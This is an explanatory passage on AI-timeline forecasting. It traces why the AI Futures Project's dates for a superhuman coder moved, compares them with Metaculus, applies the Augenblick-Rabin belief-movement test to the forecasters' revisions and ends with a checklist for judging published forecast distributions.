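The forecasts moved later in 2025 mostly because the model's equations changed. With Lifland's median parameters, the simpler version of the old model put a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December model put it in December 2031. He attributes about two of the five years to a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before that milestone. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and overstated the help from early AI systems, partly because of the interpolation bug. Another year comes from including the computing power that experiments need, and one more from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff. The last year comes from new parameter estimates, and only about 0.6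 years of that is due to time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted.

So almost nine-tenths of the shift could have happened without any new time-horizon results. The old model's median falls at the 9th percentile of the new model's distribution. This directly measures structural uncertainty in one forecast. A few months of work on the equations moved the date by five years, and a forecaster who had only sampled the old model's parameters would have had no warning.

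In April 2026 the forecasts changed mainly because of new data. The AI Futures Project adopted METR's revised task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland then cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. In the example model, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the milestone forward by 14 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change counts as judgement because METR's measurements prompted it but do not measure the required horizon.

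In August the equations changed again and the forecast dates hardly moved, which is mildly reassuring about the new equations. But from then on the forecasts were conditional on no deliberate slowdown, so the medians published before and after August are not strictly comparable.

The latest change is larger. In late July, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (interview reported in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). By November, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, nearly the same milestone, in 2027. They cited METR's study of Anthropic, so new data explain at least part of the move, but the new condition also falls between the two dates.

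In December 2025, the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI", an easier target, was October 2027. Its question list of 26 July 2026 put the median ten months later, at August 2028. The median for its more demanding question, about the first general AI system, moved from about 2033 at the start of the year to October 2032. By contrast, the AI Futures forecasters moved their AGI dates a year and a half earlier over roughly the same months.

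Forecasters on the easier question could have given a later date without thinking that AI was slowing down. Seven months had passed without the milestone, and as the example pool shows, that alone moves a median later when arrival had seemed close. The later date may also reflect the question's detailed criteria, which an AI can fail to meet while improving quickly at the coding tasks that the AI Futures Project watches. At the least, the disagreement is a reason not to treat one group's revisions as the view of forecasters in general.

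### Do forecasters change their minds too much?

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) that needs no knowledge of how the forecaster reached each number. Take one event, such as arrival by the end of 2030, and let p_0, p_1 and so on be the successive probabilities that a forecaster gives it. Movement is the sum of the squared changes:

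movement = (p_1 − p_0)² + (p_2 − p_1)² + …

Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

This holds because such a forecaster can't expect their probability to move in a particular direction. If they expected tomorrow's probability to be higher on average, they should raise today's. So the average of tomorrow's probability p′ is today's p, and the expected squared change is the average of p′² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (p′ − p′²), which also equals the average of p′² minus p² because p′ averages to p.

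For the pool's 45% chance of arrival within three years, uncertainty starts at 0.2475 and ends at zero. If the forecaster jumps directly from 45% to 100% or 0%, the movement is 0.3025 when the milestone arrives and 0.2025 when it doesn't. The average of these, weighted by 45% and 55%, is 0.2475. A forecaster who repeatedly swings between 40% and 60% adds 0.04 to the movement each time without reducing the uncertainty, which suggests overreaction to news. A forecaster whose uncertainty falls by much more than their total movement may be too slow to respond.

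We can try this on Lifland's April revision, although he published percentiles rather than a probability for every date. In December his 10th percentile for an automated coder was mid-2027 and his median was mid-2032. A straight line between them gives about a 34% probability of arrival by mid-2030. In April his median moved to mid-2030, which raised that probability to 50%. The movement is about 0.026, and uncertainty rose by the same amount instead of falling.

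That is not evidence of poor calibration, because the equality holds only on average. One of the model's developers wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive should fall over 2026 in expectation, but could easily rise, particularly if timelines turned out longer. In the model of Li and colleagues, with all parameters known, uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to the typical remaining wait, so a forecaster who could be wrong by a factor of two with two years to go could still be wrong by a factor of two with two months to go.

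Total movement can't be negative, and for a calibrated forecaster its expected value is at most the initial uncertainty, so the chance that it reaches ten times the initial uncertainty is at most one in ten. Starting from 40%, reaching that threshold would take a total movement of 2.4, or 60 swings between 40% and 60%. Sharper tests exist, and a group of forecasters with many separate questions would provide more data, but six or seven revisions of one forecast are too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated.

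The direction of a revision can be more informative if the forecaster predicted it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected his next update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines, and that update did shorten them by about a year and a half. A forecaster who knows the direction of their next revision should already have adjusted their forecast. His caution may be a good reason to prepare for several dates, but it made his published median a less accurate statement of what he believed.

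Lifland's median kept moving earlier between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. This looks like slow updating on years of surprisingly fast progress. But the test strictly applies to the probability of a fixed event, and medians can drift for other reasons. Lifland also reconstructed some of these figures from memory and old statements, and no longer recalls why he made some of the changes.

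The test counts a change in probability as movement whether it comes from a corrected equation or a new measurement, because a calibrated forecaster's probabilities already allow for the chance that their model is wrong. The five-year shift in December therefore counts, even though AI itself had not surprised anyone. Lifland had partly allowed for such an error by setting his own median later than the old model's. If the definition or condition changes, the new forecast is of a different event, and the sum of squared changes has to restart from there.

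### A checklist for a published distribution

1. Find out exactly what has to happen, who decides whether it has happened, and whether the forecast assumes that no government or company slows AI down.
2. Look for the probability that the milestone never arrives. If the curve climbs to 100%, check whether the forecaster believes that or the equation forces it.
3. Read the table of inputs, including the fixed ones, and look for any that moves the median by a decade.
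4. Check that the distribution includes models with different equations, and that they do not all depend on one set of measurements.
5. Recalculate the result with equal weights. If a decision changes, it depends on the weights, and the forecaster should have reasons for them.
6. Compare the model's own output with the adjusted forecast, and see whether each adjustment has a size and a reason.
7. Work out what the distribution implies for the next year or two. If it implies nothing that anyone could observe, the forecaster will have no early warning of being wrong.
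8. Look for past predictions with probabilities, a scoring rule chosen in advance and a grader other than the forecaster.
9. Read the dated list of revisions and sort them into new data, new equations, new judgement and new definitions. A forecaster without such a list is asking readers to take their record on trust.
10. See whether the forecaster has said what would change their mind. In April, in answer to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that a METR trend clearly growing faster than exponentially would bring its dates much closer. Statements like this let readers check later whether the forecaster moved when the evidence came in.
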